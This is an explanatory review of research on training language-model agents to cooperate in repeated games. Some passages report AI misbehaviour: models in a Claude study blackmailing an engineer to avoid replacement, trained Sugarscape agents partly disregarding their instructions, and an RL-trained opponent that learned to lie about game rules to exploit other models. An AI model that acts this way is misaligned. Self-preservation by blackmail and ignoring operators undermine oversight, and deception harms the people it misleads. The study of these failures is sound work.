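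This matters because firms can also adapt, by copying whichever agent earns the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this copying using the payoffs from their games. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. In a larger population that formed new groups at random, copying favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. A purchasing agent could therefore face increasingly selfish partners in one market and increasingly fair ones in another, even if no one retrained a model.

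### From small open models to the strongest ones

The two studies of memory used open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and the comparison of training stages used no model above 8 billion. The strongest current systems are far more capable. The studies by Han and by Huynh cover commercial models, but mostly cheaper versions meant for high-volume use. None of these studies directly measures how a frontier model behaves over hundreds of rounds.

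A model's size alone gives little assurance that it will keep cooperating over long histories. Llama-3.3-70B resisted the effect of long histories in three of four games, but the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only one. Both had mastered the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's comparison of newer models likewise found large differences between companies and no steady trend across generations, though its ten-round games were too short to reveal a memory curse. In Anthropic's software-migration experiment, Claude Mythos 5 agents usually agreed to a truce, unlike two earlier Claude models. Capable agents can evidently end retaliation in ways the small models seldom found, especially when they can talk to each other, which the players in the memory studies could not do.

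Any agent that responds to a record of past defections can get caught in a feedback loop in which two wary partners keep reacting to each other, so it is reasonable to look for this small-model finding in frontier models. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A deployed agent may also work from a summary of its history rather than a complete list of moves. The result would then depend on whether the summary includes, for example, one late delivery among forty good ones.

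Outside researchers can repeat the test with 2 and 40 visible rounds on any model they can pay to use, but they can compare training stages only if the developer releases the intermediate checkpoints. For closed frontier models, then, only the developers can find out whether demonstrations, preference judgements or later training changed how their agents respond to a long history.

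## Training on examples and principles of cooperation

The simplest way to change how a model cooperates is to rewrite the examples it imitates, the pairs of answers that judges compare, or the principles the judges apply. This leaves the training algorithm almost unchanged.

### A preference pair that includes betrayal

A few comparisons can distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, as long as the partner has defected in some of them. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered 100 boxes of paper from the same supplier three times. Each time, the supplier delivered 80, billed for 100 and promised to do better, and the agent paid in full. The supplier now wants payment in advance for a fourth order.

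| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | "Thanks for getting in touch. We value this relationship and we know shortages happen. I'll arrange the advance payment today." | "We have paid for 300 boxes and received 240. We'll pay for this order once all 100 boxes arrive. If you also send the missing 60, we can return to our usual terms." |
| **Rater who values only niceness** | Prefers it, because it is warm and says yes | Rejects it, because it accuses and refuses |
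| **Rater asked which reply better sustains fair trade** | Rejects it, because it rewards a fourth shortage | Prefers it, because it limits the loss and offers a way back |

Reply B reduces cooperation without ending it, since the firm will still buy and the supplier knows what would restore its credit. A model trained only on pairs like this might become suspicious of everybody, so the data also need a pair in which the supplier asks for the same thing after three complete deliveries. The warmer reply is better in that case, so a reward can fit both pairs only if it depends on the partner's record.

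The instructions to raters matter a great deal because training can turn a small majority among raters into a choice the model makes almost every time. If 60% of raters choose reply A, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher than the other reply. The exact solution of the training objective then multiplies the odds of reply A by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 58, so a model that began equally likely to give either reply would choose A 98% of the time. A modest preference for niceness could therefore produce an agent that almost always pays the cheat.

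### Comparing whole interactions

The judge in this example sees the history but still compares single replies. Developers can instead ask which of two complete negotiations went better. The model should then learn from its own side of the conversation only, and *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses a version of DPO that does this. For each negotiation, training adjusts the quantity

$$\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

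where $a_t$ is what the agent wrote at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that came before. Training raises this sum for the preferred negotiation relative to the rejected one. The partner's messages appear in $h_t$ but never as $a_t$, so the model can learn from negotiations with a cheat without learning to write the cheat's lines.

The mathematics of DPO is more complicated for whole conversations than for single answers. In ordinary DPO, both answers follow the same prompt, so a normalising constant that depends on the prompt cancels out. If two negotiations diverge at the second turn, their histories differ from then on, so the constants no longer cancel, as *Beyond Single-Turn* explains.

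A bigger problem for cooperation is that one verdict covers many moves. If the preferred negotiation contains a well-judged penalty at turn four and a needless insult at turn seven, training makes both more likely. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes this as coarse supervision, which makes it hard to identify the steps that caused success or failure. *SDPO* (2025) narrows the comparison to key segments of a dialogue. On SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations, agents trained this way outperformed GPT-4o and agents trained with existing versions of DPO. In a social dilemma, an obvious segment would run from the partner's first defection until the two sides have repaired the relationship or given up.

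One way to decide which interaction went better is to ask the partner. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained an agent that joins a group solving a puzzle and prompts its members to re-examine their assumptions. GPT-4o wrote several possible interventions at each turn. A second copy of the model, playing the group, responded to each intervention and scored its effect on progress from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-scoring interventions formed a preference pair. The researchers generated 6,000 pairs from 400 starting dialogues, then expanded them to 68,618 by swapping the letters and numbers in the puzzles.

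Nath and colleagues look at the response because other people reinterpret what an agent says. In one of their examples, the agent correctly suggests turning over an odd-numbered card but doesn't say to leave the even one alone, so the group turns over both and gets the puzzle wrong. They prove that DPO and related methods find the best policy only if others carry out the agent's actions unmodified. In their simulations, an agent trained to be robust to such changes led groups to more correct answers than agents trained with the usual methods.

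Everyone in those puzzles wanted the same answer, but in a social dilemma the partner has a reason to score dishonestly. The supplier in the example, for instance, would score reply A as a 10. The partner's responses are useful evidence about what an action caused, but someone other than the partner should score the action.

### One trained member in a team of five

Training on demonstrations doesn't require comparisons, because the developer writes or selects the behaviour to imitate. In the most ambitious test of this approach, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (*You Only Align Once*, May 2026) trained one "seed" agent to cooperate and to argue for cooperation, then placed it among untrained teammates.

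The main setting was the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team speak in turn, then decide by majority vote. If both teams cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points count three times in round five, five times in round eight and ten times in round ten, which makes betrayal most tempting near the end.

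The researchers first compared seven models. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, achieved the highest average combined score for the two teams, 127 out of a possible 150, and became the teacher. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 25, the lowest of the seven, and became the student. The researchers simulated 10,000 games against nine scripted opponents, using five stories, including climate policy and vaccine sharing. Kimi-K2 then wrote an ideal statement for selected turns. The researchers told it to analyse the score, answer teammates' arguments, reason about everybody's welfare, persuade rather than retaliate, and end every statement with a vote to cooperate.

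A filter then scored the results. Its four components, with their weights, were:

- how often the team voted to cooperate (0.3);
- the combined score of both teams (0.3);
- whether the other team became more cooperative (0.2);
- how often the team cooperated immediately after the other team had defected (0.2).

The researchers also removed examples that contained retaliatory reasoning or appealed only to outcomes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on what remained, using LoRA.

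On three stories that were not in the training data, untrained teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, teams with one trained member in 62.2%, and teams with five in 95.6%. The content of the training examples mattered, since five copies of the same model fine-tuned in the same way on general reasoning problems cooperated only 31% of the time. A trained member also influenced its teammates more than Kimi-K2 did, even when Kimi-K2 was prompted to cooperate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the trained member when given that prompt, but worse without it.

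The effect varied widely between stories. In a separate set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about allocating computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. The same procedure can also train agents to argue for defection, and one such agent cut cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62% to 13%.

To test whether the trained agents' arguments increased cooperation, Hsing and colleagues muted these agents so that they could announce a vote but give no reasons. With one trained agent among the five, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. With four, it fell from 98% to 50%. The researchers conclude that persuasion drives the effect. But muting must also have changed the trained agents' own votes, because four of five agents are a majority and the team would have cooperated in every round if all four had kept voting to cooperate. Writing out the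 argument was apparently part of how a trained agent reached its choice, and the test cannot separate this from the argument's effect on teammates.

### The transfer to Sugarscape

Sugarscape is a simulation in which agents move around a grid, harvest sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Half of them burn mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so most need to trade. After agreeing on a trade, each side can still refuse to hand over the goods, so every trade is a prisoner's dilemma.

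The researchers ran one population of 100 trained agents and another of 100 untrained ones, without any further training. All the agents had the same prompt, which described them as self-interested exploiters.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trades | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that did not starve | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

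This is strong evidence that the cooperative behaviour persists, because the game, the goods and the form of conversation were all new and the prompt encouraged selfishness. It also means that the trained agents partly disregarded their instructions, which an operator may or may not want.

But every agent in the successful population was trained, so the comparison is another case of self-play. It doesn't show how one trained agent would fare among 99 exploiters. The results were more modest when the researchers placed trained agents, this time with an altruistic prompt, among untrained agents with a neutral one. Trades between the two kinds succeeded about 80% of the time, but this cooperation hardly spread to trades among the neutral agents, which were private and pairwise. Those trades succeeded in 34.8% of cases when there were no trained agents, 30.2% when trained agents made up two fifths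 of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half.

### Does cooperating regardless of the opponent make an agent exploitable?

The filter's last component, which Hsing and colleagues call robustness, is the share of an opponent's defections that a team answers with cooperation. This is the same as forgivingness, $q$ in generous tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player scores zero and an unconditional cooperator scores 100%, so the filter favours behaviour that a cheat can exploit.

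According to the appendix, the main experiments used an opponent that defects in every round. The payoffs over a whole game show how much a player loses by cooperating with such an opponent.

| Team's behaviour against a constant defector | Own score | Opponent's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −150 | +150 | 0 |
| Always defects | −75 | −75 | −150 |

The cooperative team does better on the combined score, but it doubles its own loss to give its opponent the best result the game allows. If the purchasing agent behaved like this, it would spend its firm's money rewarding the supplier for continuing to cheat.

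The experiments may not all have used this opponent. In the muted teams with four seeds, for example, cooperation averaged 50% and the combined score averaged zero. Against a constant defector, the combined score can be zero only if the team cooperates every time. Some of the reported cooperation must therefore have been with opponents that sometimes cooperated, where cooperating makes much more sense.

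The measure of exploitability defined earlier gives a clearer answer. A team that followed the training examples exactly would cooperate in every round. Two such teams would earn 75 points each, while a constant defector would earn 150 against one of them, so the exploitability is 75. An opponent's best strategy against tit-for-tat is to defect in rounds eight and ten, where the stakes are highest, and cooperate otherwise. This earns 111 points, so tit-for-tat's exploitability is 36. The real seeds did not always vote to cooperate, and their votes did not always decide the team's move, so 75 is an upper figure for the policy in the data, not a measurement of the model.

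Patience can end a cycle of retaliation, and some of the scripted opponents in the training games did return to cooperation after defecting for three rounds. But a patient agent needs a limit, and the filter removed every example that might have taught one. This would be easy to fix. The teacher could write examples in which the team gives one warning, withdraws cooperation if the defections continue, and resumes when they stop. The filter could score cooperation with a partner who has cooperated separately from cooperation with one who has repeatedly defected. The forward-looking adapter has the same gap, since nearly all its training passages ended in cooperation.

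### Demonstrations calculated from a utility function

Fine-tuning can teach a conditional strategy if the examples contain one. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated their examples rather than having a model write them. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. For each of two agents, they generated 400 sets of payoffs, worked out the best strategy for each set, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the step-by-step calculations.

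The first agent maximises its own expected payoff. The second, which economists call *homo moralis*, also considers what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy as itself:

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\big(\text{own payoff, given beliefs about the other player}\big) + \kappa\,\big(\text{own payoff if the other player does the same}\big).$$

The weight $\kappa$ was one half. Both agents' examples were based on the assumption that the other player opens with cooperation 33% of the time, the rate people in an earlier experiment had expected of each other.

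Suppose two players each get 65 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 90 and its victim gets 10. The agent cooperates when it moves first, but here it moves second, and its partner has cooperated. Defecting would earn it 90 instead of 65, but it expects this chance only a third of the time, so the selfish half of the formula favours defection by about 8 points. In the moral half, two players who both return cooperation earn 65 in each role, or 130 in total, while two who both respond to it by defecting earn 90 in one role and 10 in the other, or 100 in total. This favours cooperation by 30 points, which outweighs the selfish half, so the agent cooperates.

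If the partner defects first, the moral half of the formula doesn't affect the choice, because two players who both open with cooperation never reach that situation. The selfish half then decides the choice, and the agent defects because defecting yields 25 and cooperating yields 10. The formula therefore produces conditional cooperation without any rule about punishing cheats.

The table gives the results over six sets of payoffs, with 50 sessions for each model.

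| | Opens with cooperation | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral agent learned the intended pattern, but the original GPT-4o already had it and applied it slightly more consistently. Fine-tuning made the agent more sensitive to the payoffs. Its average is lower because of one set of payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gave each player 45 but the two received a combined 100 if one exploited the other. With these payoffs, defecting in reply to cooperation is the better choice by the moral calculation, and the agent cooperated after cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. In the other five sets, it always cooperated after cooperation and never after defection.

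The self-interested agent learned its intended behaviour less well. It always cooperated on its first move, although by its own stated beliefs it would have earned more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that they included too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer. With only 400 examples, the choice of examples can give an agent a habit that the underlying theory does not support.

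Some effects of the training carried over to other games. In a trust game, the moral agent returned money to an investor 88% of the time and the self-interested agent 55%. The results are harder to interpret in a pricing test, where pairs of agents set prices for competing products. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. With a prompt that stressed long-run profit, the original GPT-4o pairs charged the most and the moral pairs the least. With a prompt that encouraged undercutting, the moral pairs often charged slightly less than 1.47.

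Customers would welcome that result, but the moral formula does not predict it. A seller that asks what would happen if its competitor charged the same price should charge more than the competitive level, because both sellers earn more when both charge more. The fine-tuning evidently changed how the model set prices, but the model did not learn the formula and apply it to a new market. The experiment also had only three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing and prompt.

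An operator could try to get the same behaviour by describing the preferences in a prompt. When Lu and colleagues did this, cooperation stayed high but did not vary systematically with the payoffs. Saponara, Abels and colleagues had more success in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), where they told eight models how much weight to give another player's earnings. The models generally became more cooperative as the weight increased. But when the researchers measured the models' own preferences, the answers shifted with the prompt and the order of the options. A model can therefore follow a preference given in a prompt without having a stable one of its own, and another prompt can replace that preference.

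### From lists of principles to explained reasons

Written principles let a developer describe good behaviour once and apply the description to any number of cases. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers using short principles. A model then compared pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human judgements about harmlessness in the reward model's training data. If the principle is to choose the most peaceful reply, an AI judge may well choose reply A in the example of the missing boxes. If the principle is to choose the reply that treats the supplier fairly given the supplier's record, the judge has a reason to choose B. The developer can change the principle and have the model judge the whole dataset again without retraining human raters.

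Companies have since begun using written principles to shape a model's character as well as rank its answers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of this process in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sycophantic one and a malicious one. A teacher model answered prompts after being given the statements, and the student answered without them. The teacher's answer was the preferred one in each DPO pair. The student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

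The training used small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The resulting characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than those created by a system prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. The three models also became more alike, with the correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

To train cooperation, a developer might add a statement such as "I keep agreements, and I stop extending credit to people who repeatedly break theirs." However, Maiya and colleagues stress that the method changes the style of answers more than their content, so a model that negotiates could become warmer without offering different terms. In the model's conversations with itself, a cooperative character also only meets another cooperative character, so a developer would have to add some partners that cheat.

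*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's current principles. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list. The new document mostly explains considerations and leaves the model to weigh them, and it directly addresses dealings with other agents. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents "if they maintain basic courtesy also", and it may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. This is much closer to conditional cooperation than to niceness, but the document doesn't specify how many short deliveries should count as adversarial.

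Askell and colleagues defend explanations partly on the grounds that narrow training can have broad effects. Training a model to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might also teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, training a model never to retaliate might teach it that its user's losses do not matter much. This is a conjecture, but it is another reason to be careful with the seed agent's training data.

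### Do explained reasons generalise better?

The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from behaving badly as an autonomous agent. Their tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant did the right thing, but the rate of bad behaviour only fell from 22% to 15%.

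The researchers then generated new answers to the same kind of situation, adding an instruction that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values and removing it before training. The assistant still acted correctly, but now it explained its actions. The rate fell to about 3%. In a third dataset, which contained no such situations, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude wrote answers in line with the constitution. Training on this dataset matched the best result from the others with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate went back up to 19%.

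The researchers also tried selecting answers with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary RLHF, which worked even worse than the first dataset. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated about how an agent should behave in such situations. This directly supports the worry that ratings of chat answers are weak evidence of how a model behaves outside chat.

These findings suggest that a developer could teach cooperation by training a model on careful advice to people whose business partners have let them down, rather than on thousands of prisoner's dilemmas. The advice would explain why to give a second chance in one case and refuse credit in another. This might not work. A model could learn not to blackmail people from a general lesson about decency, because refusing to blackmail is right in every one of Anthropic's tests. But cooperating is right with some partners and wrong with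 others, so the model would also have to keep track of what its partner has done.

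## Rewarding the whole interaction instead of the single answer

A model could learn to keep track of its partner by playing whole games and receiving a reward for how they turn out. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the rewards come from the game's payoffs, so no human has to compare answers. A computer can calculate as many rewards as training needs, but only if somebody has first written down what each outcome is worth.

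### Why training on an agent's own payoff leads to defection

The simplest reward is the agent's own payoff. Training then makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did after the move than expected from that point. In the prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does in that round, so training favours defection.

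Cooperating can score higher than defecting only if the partner responds to the agent's moves. Suppose the partner is cooperating now and reacts only to the agent's last move. The agent plans to cooperate in the next round and gives that round 90% of the weight of this one. Defecting now gains the agent 2 points. The partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3 points, or 2.7 after discounting, so defecting scores higher unless it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 74 percentage points. In Affonso's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 responded that sharply, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection. When two agents learn at once, each also sees the other defect more often regardless of its own moves, which removes the remaining reason to cooperate. Once both always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

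Researchers have known since the 1990s that small neural networks tend to end up this way. Language models start with cooperative habits, which might have protected them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play. They used GRPO, adapted to games of ten rounds, and rewarded each agent for its own payoff. There were three games:

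- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The moves were called A and B, to make the game harder to recognise.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know the values. If their claims exceed the supply, they get shares in proportion to what they claimed.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each before making their claims.

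Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored above the payoff for mutual greed before falling to it, while Llama and Gemma went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

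A very small temptation to defect was enough. If both players in Trust-and-Split leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If one player instead always claims everything, that player averages 52.5 and the other averages 25. If both claim everything, each averages 27.5. Defecting gains a player only 2.5 points a round whatever the partner does, but when both defect, each averages 22.5 points less than if both had cooperated.

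### Rewarding the sum of the payoffs

One remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating always raises the total, so the dilemma disappears. However, it raises the total by 1 point when the partner cooperates and by 3 when the partner defects, so this reward encourages cooperation most strongly with a partner that defects.

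The results in Trust-and-Split fit this arithmetic. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of payoffs averaged 49.9 points each when they played one another, almost the maximum. When these cooperators played defectors, which were trained only on their own payoff, they averaged 17.5 points and the defectors averaged 50.6. Compared with two cooperators playing each other, the defector gained less than a point and the cooperator lost about 32. Exploitability as defined earlier counts only the attacker's gain, so it would hardly reflect this loss.

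The sum is still a sensible reward when one firm runs all the agents, as in a warehouse where they share loading bays. But it would be a poor reward for the purchasing agent, which deals with suppliers whose agents somebody else trained.

### Adding a moral reward

Another remedy adds a reward for following a moral rule or a penalty for breaking it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA for 1,000 episodes, with either tit-for-tat or a second learning model as its partner. The prompt showed the payoffs and both players' last moves, and called the options "action1" and "action2". A lone defector earned 4 points instead of the usual 5, and the other payoffs were the standard 3, 1 and 0.

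They compared four rewards: the agent's own payoff, the sum of both payoffs ("utilitarian"), a penalty of 3 points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated ("deontological"), and the agent's own payoff combined with that penalty. The next table shows how much more an agent earns in one round by cooperating than by defecting. The difference is the same whatever the partner does in that round.

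| Reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of payoffs | +2 | +2 |
| Penalty only | +3 | 0 |
| Own payoff with penalty | +2 | −1 |

Only own payoff with the penalty favours cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. It amounts to a reward for tit-for-tat.

The trained agents' behaviour mostly matched the predictions in the table. With their own payoff as the reward, they learned to defect. With the sum, they achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, and with the penalty alone, they almost never defected against a cooperator. With both their own payoff and the penalty, they cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against a cooperator. Two tit-for-tat players starting from a random position would do the same, because they would cooperate throughout, defect throughout or take turns defecting,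 depending on where they began. The agents therefore probably learned something close to tit-for-tat, including its inability to recover from a mistake.

The own-payoff result is odd, however, because constant defection is a bad strategy against tit-for-tat. Over five rounds, starting from mutual cooperation, it earns 8 points, while constant cooperation earns 15. Training probably credited each move with only that round's payoff. If so, the moral reward was closer to a score for one move, given the history, than a reward for the whole interaction. This wouldn't explain every drift to defection, because Piche and colleagues counted later rounds and their agents also became greedy.

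Moral rewards could also partly undo selfish training. Some agents trained for 500 episodes on their own payoff and then 500 on the sum or the penalty. By the end of training, they cooperated less than agents given a moral reward throughout, but they played similarly in later tests.

Those tests used the prisoner's dilemma and four other simple games, with new names for the moves and a partner that chose at random. Agents trained on the penalty almost always kept to their rule in all five. Agents trained on the sum cooperated regardless of the partner or the payoffs, even in a game where defection was best for the total, so they had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise joint payoffs. All the tests shared the same format, and some of what the agents learned was tied to the labels. Their behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", and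 they showed the same habits on unrelated prompts that used those labels but had no payoffs.

In a harder test of transfer, *Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned a model only on numerical games with no moral language, and the model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. A developer who trained the purchasing agent on the two-player prisoner's dilemma alone might therefore get very little of this benefit. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for choosing in line with an ethical theory in written dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the score for deontological choices rose by 0.450 to 0.657, while virtue ethics proved harder to teach. But choosing well in a written dilemma is much easier than responding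 well to a partner over many rounds.

The two moral rewards require different information. To reward the sum of both payoffs, a developer must know the partner's payoff, and suppliers, for example, rarely disclose theirs. To apply the penalty, the developer needs only a record of the partner's last move, but someone has to decide whether a late delivery with an apology counts as a defection.

### Accounting for what the partner learns

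A third remedy keeps the agent's own payoff as the goal but accounts for the fact that the partner also chooses its moves for a reason. If the agent makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner, it will get more cooperation. Researchers call this opponent shaping. LOLA, the algorithm from the experiments with Bach and Stravinsky, does this by simulating the partner's next learning step. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule that needs much less computation.

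Write $A^1_t$ for the agent's advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ for its partner's. Ordinary training changes the probability of the agent's move in proportion to $A^1_t$. Duque and colleagues add two assumptions: the partner also learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses move $b$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^2(s,b)}$, where $Q^2$ is the total the partner can expect after that move. The extra term follows in three steps:

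1. The partner's expected total $Q^2$ depends on how the agent will respond later. By changing its own policy, the agent therefore changes what the partner does now.
2. If the partner's move in round $k$ left the agent better off than expected, the agent benefits from making that move more valuable to the partner. If the move left the agent worse off, it benefits from making the move less valuable. To a first approximation, this adds $\beta A^1_k \nabla Q^2(s_k, b_k)$ to the update, where $\nabla$ is the rate of change as the agent's own weights change.
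3. The agent can raise or lower $Q^2$ only through its own moves. A later move in round $t$ helps the partner by $A^2_t$, so the update for that move collects a product of $A^2_t$ with the agent's advantages in every earlier round.

With older rounds weighted less, the total credit for the agent's move in round $t$ is

$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. Training makes the move more likely if $C_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

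Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice early. This costs the agent a little, so $A^1_t = -0.5$, and helps the supplier, so $A^2_t = 1.5$. In the two previous rounds, the supplier delivered short and the agent's advantages were −2 and then −1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$C_t = -0.5 + 0.9 \times 1.5 \times \big(0.81 \times (-2) + 0.9 \times (-1)\big) = -0.5 - 3.402 = -3.902.$$

Training makes early payment much less likely after a history like this. If the last two deliveries had gone well, with advantages of 2 and then 1, the new term would be +3.402 and the credit +2.902, so training would make early payment more likely. Ordinary training would give the move a credit of −0.5 in both cases. The new term alone has these effects:

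| | The move helps the partner | The move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Past rounds went well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Past rounds went badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

The rule rewards conditional cooperation without anyone labelling a move as cooperation or defection. In tests with small neural networks, Duque and colleagues' agents learned to play the prisoner's dilemma much like tit-for-tat.

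One weakness of the formula is that past advantages measure how well the agent did, but not who was responsible. If paper prices jumped for everyone, the purchasing agent would do worse than expected and might learn to punish an honest supplier. Comparing the agent's result with results from other games that had the same random events removes some of the effect of bad luck.

If $\beta$ is too large, the new term can dominate the agent's own payoff. Piche and colleagues found that agents could then increase the term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Duque and colleagues prove that the term vanishes once the players reach an equilibrium. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the rule has to take effect before the agents settle there.

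### Advantage Alignment with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted the rule to language models and trained Qwen-2.5-7B on their three games, with eight runs per game. They estimated advantages by playing several games from the same random seed and comparing each result with the average of the others. In about half the games, an agent played against one of its stored earlier versions. Calculating the advantages during training requires both players' payoffs, but the trained agent gets only the information an ordinary player would.

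In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. The next table lists average points per round in the other games, with scores in the same order as the players' names.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
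| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and defector | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The agents lost very little to defectors and earned much more with one another than defectors did. In a sample game of Trust-and-Split, one agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own and returned to sharing once its partner did. A prompt telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is easy to tell what counts as copying the partner's move.

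On average, the agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. But the averages include two runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play, at least in Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. If the agents in those two runs treated cooperators exactly as a defector would, the agents in the other six averaged about 43 points in Trust-and-Split and the cooperators about 44, so those agents did not exploit the cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the same correction gives the agents about 131 points and the cooperators about 114. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a good part of the apparent exploitation came from the failed runs.

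A failure rate of one in four is a serious problem, although a developer can detect greedy runs and discard them. In the failed runs, the probabilities used in training stopped matching those of the text the model was generating, and its language began to drift. All three runs on Olmo3 7B, an open model from another family, also failed. They used the settings chosen for Qwen, and they broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Other settings might have worked, but so far the positive results for language models come from one model family and from two-player games.

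Another limitation is that when Piche and colleagues had two Advantage Alignment agents play each other, both always came from the same training run. Agents trained separately by two firms might coordinate as badly as LOLA agents from different runs often did, especially when several fair divisions are possible.

### Opponents trained to exploit

A fixed set of partners may not include the one that would do the most damage, so Piche and colleagues trained a new opponent against each agent they wanted to test. The opponent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was rewarded for its own payoff and learned while the agent under test did not.

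The opponent did badly at first against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, but began to exploit it after about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split. It had learned to lie about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it sometimes said that scissors beat rock and that its partner should therefore claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning to work out the arithmetic of the split. An opponent trained against GPT-5 Nano learned the same trick after about 150 steps, though in only one run.

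Both victims used low reasoning effort, and a stronger model would probably notice such a crude lie. However, nobody taught the opponent to deceive. It found the lie by trying messages and keeping the ones that worked. Anyone with repeated access to a firm's purchasing agent could search for the agent's weaknesses the same way.

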